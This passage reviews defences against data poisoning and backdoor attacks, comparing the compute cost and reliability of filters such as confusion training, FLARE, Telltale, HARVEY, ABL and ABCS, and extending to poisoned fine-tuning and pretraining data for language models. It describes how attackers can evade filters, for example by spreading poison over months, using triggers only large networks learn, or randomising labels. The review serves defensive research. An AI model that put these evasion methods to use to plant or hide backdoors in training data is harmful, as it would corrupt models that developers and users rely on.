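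This split between the two kinds of step is uncertain because it assumes a batch size of 128 and 200 epochs, which are the settings for training an ordinary backdoored model. The six trainings inside the filter may have used other settings. The artifact appendix, in which Qi and colleagues explain how to reproduce their results, gives neither a batch size nor a training length. If the inner trainings were shorter than assumed, the confusion steps took up more of the measured time, but the totals of 150 and 93 minutes would be the same.

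A fixed number of confusion steps adds relatively less to a longer training run. On ImageNet, 90 epochs with 256 images per batch take about 457,000 steps, and 36,000 confusion steps are 8% of that. On Ember, the malware dataset, ten epochs with 512 samples per batch take only about 11,700 steps. If Qi and colleagues used the same number of confusion steps there, those steps alone would equal three full runs, and the whole procedure nearly six. The ImageNet experiments still take more time in total. The artifact appendix lists 160 compute-hours for them and 3 for all the Ember experiments, on a machine with two A100 graphics cards. The 160 hours cover three attacks and an unpoisoned control, or about 40 hours for each.

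### Running the procedure again

A developer can train more than one final model on the same filtered dataset. Training ten, for instance to compare settings, takes 12 full runs with confusion training and 11 with a post-hoc filter, compared with 10 without a filter.

A post-hoc filter can also take less compute than two training runs. Its first model comes from ordinary training, so if the filter flags nothing, the defender can use that model and skip the second run. SCR removed nothing from the unpoisoned datasets in its tests, so the total there would be about one training run. If SCR misses an attack, skipping the second run leaves the defender no worse off, because retraining on the same data would plant the same backdoor. Confusion training doesn't allow this shortcut, because its first model is useless as a classifier.

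New data increase the total compute much more. Suppose a dataset grows every month by a tenth of its original size, and the developer trains a new model from scratch each time. The twelve trainings in the first year use as much compute as 1 + 1.1 + 1.2 + … + 2.1 = 18.6 full runs on the original dataset. Filtering the whole dataset again each month raises this to about 37 runs with a post-hoc filter and about 56 with confusion training.

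Filtering only the new images would take far less compute. Each month, a post-hoc filter would need a first model trained on just that month's images, a tenth as many as in the original data, and the year would take about 21 full runs. But an attacker can spread the poison over several months. If 150 stamped images arrive 15 at a time, a first model trained on one month's images may never learn to associate the white square with the attacker's label. The filter would then have nothing to detect, and the final model would be trained on all 150.

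In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on a small poisoned set could fail to learn the backdoor, yet the same poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show that the trigger, and not something else the poisoned examples share, goes with the planted behaviour. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. A delivery that is harmless by itself may therefore do harm when combined with the rest of the data. To catch this, the defender has to train the first model on the combined dataset, which brings back the higher cost.

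### Filtering with a small model

The main way to reduce these figures is to use a smaller network for the first model than for the final one. If training the final network takes *r* times as much compute as training the small one, the total in full runs of the final network is 1 + 1/*r* for a post-hoc filter and about 1 + 2/*r* for confusion training. With *r* = 10, that is 1.1 and 1.2. With *r* = 100, either method adds at most about 2%, and the extra compute is no longer a serious objection.

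Qi and colleagues did this in their ImageNet test, where ResNet18 filtered the data for ViT-B/16, a network with roughly ten times as many parameters. None of the three backdoors (BadNets, Trojan and Blend) survived, and the final models were as accurate as when the data contained no poison. They ran each experiment only once because it took so much computation. They also don't report results for ViT-B/16 trained on the unfiltered data, though with some 13,000 poisoned images the backdoors would very likely form.

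The test does not cover poison that only the larger network can learn. ResNet18 had learned all three backdoors, with attack success rates of at least 93.7% before filtering, so the filter could detect the poison. If a trigger were too complex for ResNet18 to learn, the filter could miss it. Confusion training flags images whose labels the first model still fits, and ResNet18 could not use such a trigger to fit the labels. The filter would treat the poisoned images as ordinary mislabeled ones, and the defender would keep them. ViT-B/16 might then learn the trigger. An attacker who knows that defenders filter with small networks has a reason to look for such a trigger.

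Two findings suggest that the worry is realistic, though neither tests it directly. In the first, Qi and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same Adap-Blend attack. Poisoned and clean images were much further apart in the features of the standard ResNet18, which has 11.2 million parameters, than in those of a reduced ResNet20, which has 270,000. A network can therefore be so small that the traces a post-hoc filter needs become faint.

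The second concerns language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would come to favour a particular public figure. They made 30 such datasets, each for a different figure, and trained the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on each. The poison had an effect for more of the figures in the largest model than in the smaller two. A defender who filtered with the smallest model could therefore see little sign of poison that works on the largest. These datasets had no trigger, so the result may not carry over to backdoors.

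### Fine-tuning language models

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, it learns a task or a style of answering from a much smaller set of examples. An attacker can poison the data for either stage, but repeating pretraining costs far more than repeating fine-tuning.

There appears to be no published test of the complete procedure on a generative language model, with a clean set, a first model trained on the suspect data, deletion, retraining and measured costs. The nearest is a defence for models that summarise documents, by Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. The poison in their tests has no trigger. It makes the model write summaries that, for example, reverse the tone of the document or get a fact wrong. The defence has four steps:

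1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate each training example's influence, meaning how much it changes the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% with the most influence as candidates.
3. Flag candidates that fail a check for the suspected kind of poison, such as a summary whose sentiment is the opposite of the document's.
4. Raise the model's loss on the flagged examples for up to 50 steps, so that it unlearns them.

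The first two steps closely follow the procedure for images. The top 20% contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples. Keeping only the top 10% lowered this to 71% to 73%, while keeping half of the data tripled the false positives. The defence saves money in the last step, which replaces retraining. On one A6000 graphics card, scoring takes less than an hour for a model with 400 million parameters, and unlearning about 1,000 flagged examples takes 30 to 40 minutes. Thota and Nilizadeh put the cost of the repair at a quarter to a sixth of full retraining. The total would then be about 1.2 times the cost of one fine-tuning run, plus the cost of scoring if their comparison leaves it out.

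The estimated time for unlearning does not seem to match the settings. Fifty steps with 16 examples each make 800 gradient calculations, but the estimate of 30 to 40 minutes is based on 50,000, as if each step went through all the flagged examples. If the smaller number is right, unlearning takes even less time. The defence is less thorough than a good image filter. After unlearning, the model no longer showed the planted behaviour for 85.3% of the poisoned samples on average, and for 78% to 82% when the attacker had adapted to the defence.

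Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without clean documents could instead use the training examples with the least influence. But calculating influence already requires documents to measure the loss on. If those come from the suspect data, the result depends on how much poison they contain.

For backdoors in fine-tuning data, the best timings come from a filter that needs neither a clean set nor a first training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, scored question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 samples with Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters). This took 99 to 209 seconds per dataset, or 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample. Two rival filters that cluster the samples took 194 to 584 seconds and 249 to 964 seconds. Since fine-tuning went through the data three times and scoring goes through it once, *D* is at most about a third of a full run. Even a full second fine-tuning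 would be practical at this scale. When no samples were poisoned, the *GradSentry* filter kept 97.2% of them on average, but only 89.4% on one of the four datasets.

### When filtering fine-tuning data fails

A filter that takes little compute is not worth using if it leaves the poison in place. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested one such filter against an attack that taught Llama-7B to refuse certain requests by poisoning 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning samples. The filter deleted the half of the data with the highest loss, on the assumption that models learn poison more slowly than ordinary examples. It removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have. About 52 poisoned samples remained among 5,000, so the poisoning rate was still about 1%. The poisoned samples did not have unusually high loss because a refusal is easier to learn than a full answer.

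The test by Draganov and colleagues most resembles the filtering and retraining described for images. They filtered the poisoned data in several ways, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on the rest, and asked it 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the attacker's choice.

| Filter | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
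|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Spectral Signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE did no better than random deletion. The classifier, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, stopped only one of the attacks, even though it had been given labelled examples of poison for exactly these four targets, an advantage no real defender would have.

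The comparison puts the two statistical filters at a disadvantage because every sample in these datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority from which the poison could stand out. The features also came from a general-purpose sentence encoder rather than a first model trained on the suspect data. In a separate experiment, Draganov and colleagues made half of the data clean and tied the planted preference to a trigger. The attack still survived filtering by a language model that had been told how the attack worked, but they did not report results for Spectral Signatures or SPECTRE in that case. It is still unknown how those two filters would perform with a first model and mostly clean data.

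### Pretraining

Retraining takes the most computing when the poison is in the pretraining data, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that undoing poison at this stage may require training from scratch on data that is also the hardest to vet. Scoring the data also adds a larger share of computing than it does for image networks. An image network goes through its data dozens or hundreds of times, so one more pass for scoring adds very little, while pretraining typically goes through most documents about once. A training step takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model forward, so extracting features with a model of the final size takes about a third of a full run. With a post-hoc filter, training, scoring and retraining would then take about 2.3 full runs instead of 2. A filter that calculates a gradient for every document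 could use as much computing as a full run for scoring alone.

A small first model would help here even more than with images. The best evidence that one might work comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

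Since the smallest model learned the same backdoor as the largest, it could in principle serve as a first model. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so training a model with 600 million parameters on the 13-billion model's data would take about 5% of the compute of a full run. Scoring would add less than 2%, for a total of about 1.06 full runs without any repetition. But Souly and colleagues trained their smallest model on at most about a tenth of that text, and they did not test any filter. Gibberish is also simple to learn, and a more complex backdoor might need a larger model.

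The harder problem is that the poison is rare. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and the filter finds all 250 poisoned ones.

| False removal rate | Clean documents deleted | Clean deletions for each poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 million | 80,000 |
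| 1% | 10 million | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 0.000025% | 250 | 1 |

In a corpus of this size, a false removal rate of 1%, as in the running example, would probably do little harm to the final model if the deletions were spread evenly, because 990 million documents would remain. But there would be too many deletions for people to check. At one minute per document, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read all 10 million. In the running example, a defender could look through the 650 deleted images in an afternoon and would probably discover the trigger.

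A high detection rate would also not be enough against an attacker who plants more documents. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for this attack to work, so a filter that leaves no more than 100 would stop it. The filter would have to catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 96% of 2,500, or 99.6% of 25,000. Even 25,000 documents would make up only 0.016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

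Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. This may not hold for every attack. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the poisoned share mattered and adding clean data would weaken the attack. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect cannot rely on adding clean data.

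Trusted data may be easier to get for pretraining than for image classification. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 has a 97.5% chance of being entirely clean. With 25,000 poisoned documents, that chance falls to 8%, but a sample of 2,000 would still be clean 95% of the time. A sample of 2,000 can represent the ordinary images in a ten-class dataset but is too small to represent the web, so any rare language or subject missing from it might look like poison. *BhashaGuard* (2026), on Hindi text models, points out that large, reliable clean datasets may not exist for languages with few digital resources.

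Filtering a corpus before pretraining can be affordable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports using a list of blocked terms and a trained classifier, in several stages, to remove text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Models trained on the filtered text kept their general abilities. However, that filter looked for a known subject and did not require training a first model on poisoned data, whereas a backdoor filter has to find a trigger that nobody has described. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers a related approach in which a generative model cleans each suspicious sample without knowing the trigger. It judges the method more practical for curated fine-tuning sets and high-risk parts of a corpus than for all pretraining data, because processing each sample is too expensive at web scale. At the 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample measured for GradSentry,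 one graphics card would need between 230 and 580 days to process a billion samples, and web documents are often longer than the questions and answers in those tests.

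## Defences that drop the clean set or the second training

Some defenders have no trusted images, and others lack the resources to train a first model and discard it. A defender without a clean set can use Meta-Sift to extract one from the suspect data, or can rely on an assumption about how poison behaves during training, most commonly that networks learn it faster than clean data.

### Do networks learn poison first?

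In the running example, the loss on the 150 stamped images should fall almost to zero while the loss on ordinary photographs is still high, because a white square is much easier to recognise than an airplane. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by tracking BadNets and WaNet over the first ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. With a single target class, each attack's success rate quickly approached 100%.

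They also ran all-to-all and untargeted versions of each attack. In the untargeted versions, the attacker gives the poisoned images random labels and only wants the model to make mistakes. The attack success rate stayed below clean accuracy in all these versions and was close to zero in the untargeted ones. An all-to-all trigger is harder to learn because the label it should produce depends on the rest of the picture. Random labels follow no rule, so the network can fit them only by memorising each image.

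Gao, Peng and colleagues found two more exceptions in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025). When a trigger works on only one source class, as in TaCT, the loss on poisoned images is often higher than on clean ones. With Narcissus at its usual poisoning rate of 0.05%, the loss on poisoned images was higher throughout training. A defence that looks for quickly learned images can therefore miss four known kinds of attack.

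### FLARE: unusual activations in every layer

Hou and colleagues' filter, also called FLARE, does not rely on learning speed. It looks for traces of the poison in all layers of the first model, because the layer that best separates poisoned from clean images varies with the attack. After ordinary training, the defender

1. finds the least likely activation in each channel's output for every image, judged by a bell curve with the mean and variance that the network's normalisation layers have recorded;
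2. combines these values from all layers and compresses them to a few dimensions;
3. leaves out the last layer, then the one before it, and so on, until the larger of two clusters holds together;
4. splits the whole dataset into two clusters and deletes the more stable one.

The third step is necessary because late layers separate classes, such as cats and airplanes, which would split the clean data into many clusters. Stability in the fourth step is the range of densities over which a cluster stays whole. Images that share a trigger should form a compact cluster that stays whole as the required density rises, while clean images, which are more varied, should split sooner. FLARE therefore needs neither a clean set nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. It works on the whole dataset at once, so the number of target classes does not matter.

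Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, nearly all at a poisoning rate of 10%. FLARE detected at least 95.8% of the poison in 21 of them and 80.5% in the untargeted version of WaNet. It never removed more than 0.3% of the clean images. Confusion training detected at most 15.5% of the poison in the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks. It detected 4.1% in all-to-all BadNets, although Qi and colleagues had reported 86.6% for an all-to-all attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. Confusion training has difficulty with high poisoning rates, which may explain part of the gap.

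FLARE did much worse when Yang and colleagues compared it with SCR. The table shows its average detection and false removal rates, in percent, and the number of attacks in which it found most of the poison.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False removal rate | Attacks with at least 88% detected | Attacks with at most 7% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3 | 10.3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7 | 1.1 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
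| Tiny ImageNet | 33.3 | 0.3 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

No result fell between these two groups. Against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, FLARE detected 0.9% of the poison and deleted 49.7% of the clean images, which suggests that it split the clean data in two and deleted one half. Most of these attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. But the lower rates cannot fully explain these results, because Hou and colleagues had detected nearly all of the ISSBA poison at rates from 2% to 10%, and Yang and colleagues used 5%.

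The stability threshold may matter more. Hou and colleagues set it to 0.02 and found that values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked equally well. At 0.04, FLARE deleted 33.9% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it deleted 40.7% in an all-to-all attack. The suitable threshold may also differ between sets of trained networks.

FLARE normally takes two full training runs, but Hou and colleagues also tested a way to skip the second. They made the backdoored model unlearn the flagged images while continuing to train it on the remaining data in the same epochs. Across 15 attacks on CIFAR-10, this left attack success rates of at most 6.6% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. These results are much better than those of the repair methods described earlier, presumably because the defender has far more clean data and a large sample of the poisoned images.

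### Following each image's loss over time

Gao and colleagues' method, Telltale, treats each training image's loss after every epoch as a time series and looks for a pattern that the poisoned images share, whether their losses are high or low.

The defender trains the first model normally until the validation loss levels off, then uses only the losses after that point, because Gao and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images differ more clearly once training has converged. In four tests with 120 epochs, this kept roughly the last 25 to 34 epochs. A small network compresses each image's series of losses, and a Fourier transform describes the result as a sum of waves, which captures how quickly the values rise and fall. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups the images. It doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so an unpoisoned dataset can stay in a single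 cluster.

In plots of one BadNets attack, the raw losses of poisoned and clean images were thoroughly mixed. Compressing the losses barely helped separate the two groups, but after the transform the poisoned images formed a dense group of their own. The comparison with a time series does not fully explain this, because the transform works on the compressed series, whose entries need not correspond to successive epochs. The transform's waves therefore have no obvious meaning in terms of training.

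| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate (%) | Detection rate (%) | False removal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Blend | 1 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 5 | 97.3 | 0.2 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 97.2 | 0.2 |

Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.5% and a false removal rate of at most 0.6% across all their experiments, which include Narcissus and source-specific triggers. The method also worked on audio, text and regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Most other filters need class labels, so they cannot handle regression.

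Telltale takes about two full training runs. Measuring the losses in separate passes, and only after convergence, adds less than a tenth of a run. The main reason for caution is that none of the retests cited here included Telltale.

### Strengthening the backdoor to find the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, assume that networks learn poisoned data faster than clean data, and try to widen that gap. Their method, HARVEY, trains a reference model that learns the backdoor and little else. Confusion training has the same aim, but it erases the ordinary task using trusted images, while HARVEY uses images from the suspect training set that look clean.

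1. Train a model on all the data for 20 epochs and select the half of the images with the lowest losses.
2. Train a new reference model on the selected images for ten epochs, then raise its loss on the images that look clean for one epoch.
3. Flag every image whose label the reference model now considers likely, and select the half of the flagged images with the lowest losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds in total, continuing with the same reference model.
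5. Return some of the flagged images to the dataset, delete the rest and train the final model from scratch.

After 20 rounds, the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most of that class's clean images. The reference model from the first round can still distinguish these images from the poison, so in step 5 the defender uses it to decide which images to return.

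Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of HARVEY's success to sorting images by reverse cross-entropy. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to an image's label, this loss is *C*(1 − *p*), where *C* is a constant, while ordinary cross-entropy is −ln *p*. Both losses put the images in the same order, so for a given model only the cut-off can change which images are flagged. HARVEY cuts at *C*/2, or *p* = 50%. The equivalent cut-off for ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69, but the comparison used 5, or *p* = 0.7%, which flags far more clean images. Clean accuracy against BadNets was 93.3% with reverse cross-entropy and 89.9% with ordinary cross-entropy.

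In the original tests on CIFAR-10, most attacks poisoned 10% of the data. HARVEY detected at least 98.5% of the poison with ResNet18, and the final attack success rates were below 2%. Judging by the reported precision, it also deleted 3–9% of the clean images. The procedure took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, with 1.0 spent finding the poison and 0.8 training the final model.

An attacker could try to mislead HARVEY with data that is even easier to learn than the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by filling part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. Attack success rates stayed below 3%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced other images.

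Later tests by the same researchers found weaknesses in HARVEY. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and found that Adap-Blend still succeeded 75.4% of the time after HARVEY. An attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger succeeded 39.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 51 points over five runs. HARVEY failing completely in two runs and succeeding in the other three would give about these figures. On traffic signs, both attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time.

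### One training, then unlearning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids both the clean set and the second training. It starts by training on all the data for 20 epochs with a modified loss,

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image. Above γ, training lowers ℓ as usual. Below γ, the sign changes and training pushes ℓ up again. Clean images therefore tend to stay near γ, while images that the network learns very quickly can slip below it. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses, continues training on the rest, and finally spends five epochs raising the loss on the images set aside.

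Unlike an ordinary filter, ABL can leave most of the poisoned images in the training data. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, it sets aside 500 images and trains on at least 4,500 poisoned ones. It relies on its last step to remove the model's association between the trigger and "airplane". The defender ends up with one repaired model and a dataset that is still poisoned.

The method is fast, taking the time of 1.1 to 1.3 full training runs in the 2025 tests, but it often fails. With γ fixed at 0.5, Zhao and Wressnegger measured average attack success rates of 60.0% for WaNet and 62.4% for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. The method also greatly reduces accuracy when there is no attack, because the 1% of the data it unlearns is then ordinary images. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.4% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet.

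### Learning the features without labels

Decoupled training, which Kunzhe Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, also needs no clean set but takes far more computation. It begins with 1,000 epochs of self-supervised learning, which ignores labels, so the network should group a stamped cat with other cats even if it is labelled "airplane". Next, the defender uses the labels to train only the last layer for ten epochs. The stamped cat now has a high loss because its label doesn't match the cats it is grouped with. Finally, the defender trains for 200 epochs, keeping the labels on the half of the data with the lowest losses and using the other half as unlabelled images.

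Poison should now be harder to fit than clean data, which is the reverse of the usual assumption. In the 2025 tests, it often was not. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the half without labels contained only 42% of the Blend poison, less than the 50% expected of a random half. On Tiny ImageNet, it contained at most about 4% of the poison from any attack, so nearly all the poison kept its labels. This may be because self-supervised learning groups images with the trigger together, which makes their shared label easy to learn.

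The defence also failed in the 2026 tests on Tiny ImageNet, where every attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. It took as much compute as 12 to 39 full training runs, depending on the dataset and on the length of the ordinary training used for comparison. Few defenders who lack the compute for a second run could use this method, unless they need a self-supervised network anyway.

### Keeping only the informative images

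Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 method, ABCS, shortens the second training. It trains the final model on a coreset, a smaller set of images that still gives good accuracy. Like Meta-Sift, it can leave out any image that looks suspicious.

It selects images by entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is. If the model gives class *c* the probability *p*(*c*), the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

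With ten equally likely classes, the entropy *H* is 2.30. If one class has a probability of 99.9% and the others share the rest, *H* is about 0.01. Easy images reach low entropy early in training, and poisoned ones should too. The defender trains for ten epochs to warm up, then for another 40 to collect scores. The defender scales the entropies to between 0 and 1 in each epoch and averages them for each image, because the most uncertain images in any single epoch often include a lot of poison. The images with the highest averages form the coreset.

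ABCS also widens the gap during these 40 epochs. After each ordinary epoch, it trains the model to give flatter outputs on images with above-average entropy. With ten classes, the target is 19% for the image's own label and 9% for each of the others. This keeps the model's predictions uncertain on difficult clean images while they remain confident on poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, the ABCS coreset contained 54% to 58% of the images. Training on it for 200 epochs is equivalent to about 110 epochs on the full dataset, and the warm-up and scoring add another 50. With its other steps included, the defence took 0.97 full runs. The saving depends on how many images are redundant. ABCS took 0.75 full runs on traffic signs, where a coreset from data poisoned with Blend held 33% of the images, and 1.25 on Tiny ImageNet, where the coreset held 82%.

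The next table shows results from the 2026 tests, in percent. The attack success rates cover eight attacks on each of the two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: average ASR | Highest ASR | Traffic signs: average ASR | Highest ASR | Clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 25.6 | 62.4 | 57.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| Decoupled training | 28.7 | 99.8 | 38.5 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| HARVEY | 15.3 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
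| ABCS | 1.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 94.8 |

Ordinary training reached 94.6% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so discarding almost half of the images did not reduce accuracy. The model had already learned most of the discarded images well. On traffic signs, where classes differ in size, ABCS matched or exceeded ordinary training on the two hardest classes.

The worst result on both datasets was against Adap-Blend. About 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images remained in the CIFAR-10 coreset, as many as in the running example, but the attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time. Some cover samples may also have remained and counteracted the poison.

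ABCS also resisted all-to-all attacks, even though networks learn those slowly. Hou and colleagues looked only at the first ten epochs, whereas ABCS collects scores for 40 epochs after its warm-up. The model may learn the poisoned images late and still be more confident about them than about difficult clean images.

An attacker can undermine that confidence by giving some poisoned images random labels. When half of the poisoned images had random labels, the Dynamic attack succeeded 30.0% of the time after ABCS. The random labels also lowered the attack's success rate without any defence to 71.3%. Narcissus may be a greater danger, because ABCS would probably keep images whose losses stay above those of clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test Narcissus.

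### Choosing a method

The table also includes the three main filters that use a clean set. Ranges of running time come from measurements on different datasets.

| Method | Clean data needed | Full runs, including the final model | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 250 to 2,000 images | about 3 | the backdoor survives when the ordinary task is erased | Narcissus |
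| ASSET | 10 to 1,000 images | 2, plus the detector | poison is foreign to the clean set | very unequal classes |
| SCR | about 30 per class | 2 | one target class with a shared shift | none published; all-to-all attacks untested |
| FLARE | none | 2 | poison forms the more stable cluster | ISSBA, WaNet and Adap-Blend in retests |
| Telltale | none | about 2 | poisoned images have similar loss patterns after convergence | none published; no retest |
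| HARVEY | none | 1.8 | the network learns poison faster | Adap-Blend, low-frequency trigger |
| ABL | none | 1.1 to 1.3 | the network learns poison faster | WaNet, Adap-Blend; unpoisoned data |
| Decoupled training | none | 12 to 39 | poisoned labels look wrong without supervised features | every attack tested on Tiny ImageNet |
| ABCS | none | 0.75 to 1.25 | the model is more confident about poison | random labels on half of the poison |

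A defender who can find 30 trustworthy images per class should usually collect them and run SCR. Its results are better than those of any method here that has been retested, and the extra work is small with only ten classes. Methods without a clean set become more attractive when there are hundreds of classes or when all-to-all attacks are a serious concern.

Without trusted images, ABCS is the best first choice for someone who wants one accurate model and has enough compute for about one full training run. ABL and HARVEY are hard to recommend over it, though all the evidence for that ranking comes from the researchers who designed ABCS. ABCS suits large datasets with many similar images. When Zhao and Wressnegger applied it to data that an attacker had already reduced to an informative half, clean accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

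ABCS and ABL are poorly suited to cleaning a dataset for other people, because ABCS discards a large part of the clean data and ABL leaves most of the poison in place. Telltale looks most suitable in theory, especially for rare poison, source-specific triggers or data without classes. FLARE is better documented against all-to-all and untargeted attacks that poison several percent of the data. Both start from one ordinary training run, so a defender can apply them to the same model and compare the images they flag. If FLARE flags half of the dataset for removal, it has probably chosen the wrong cluster.
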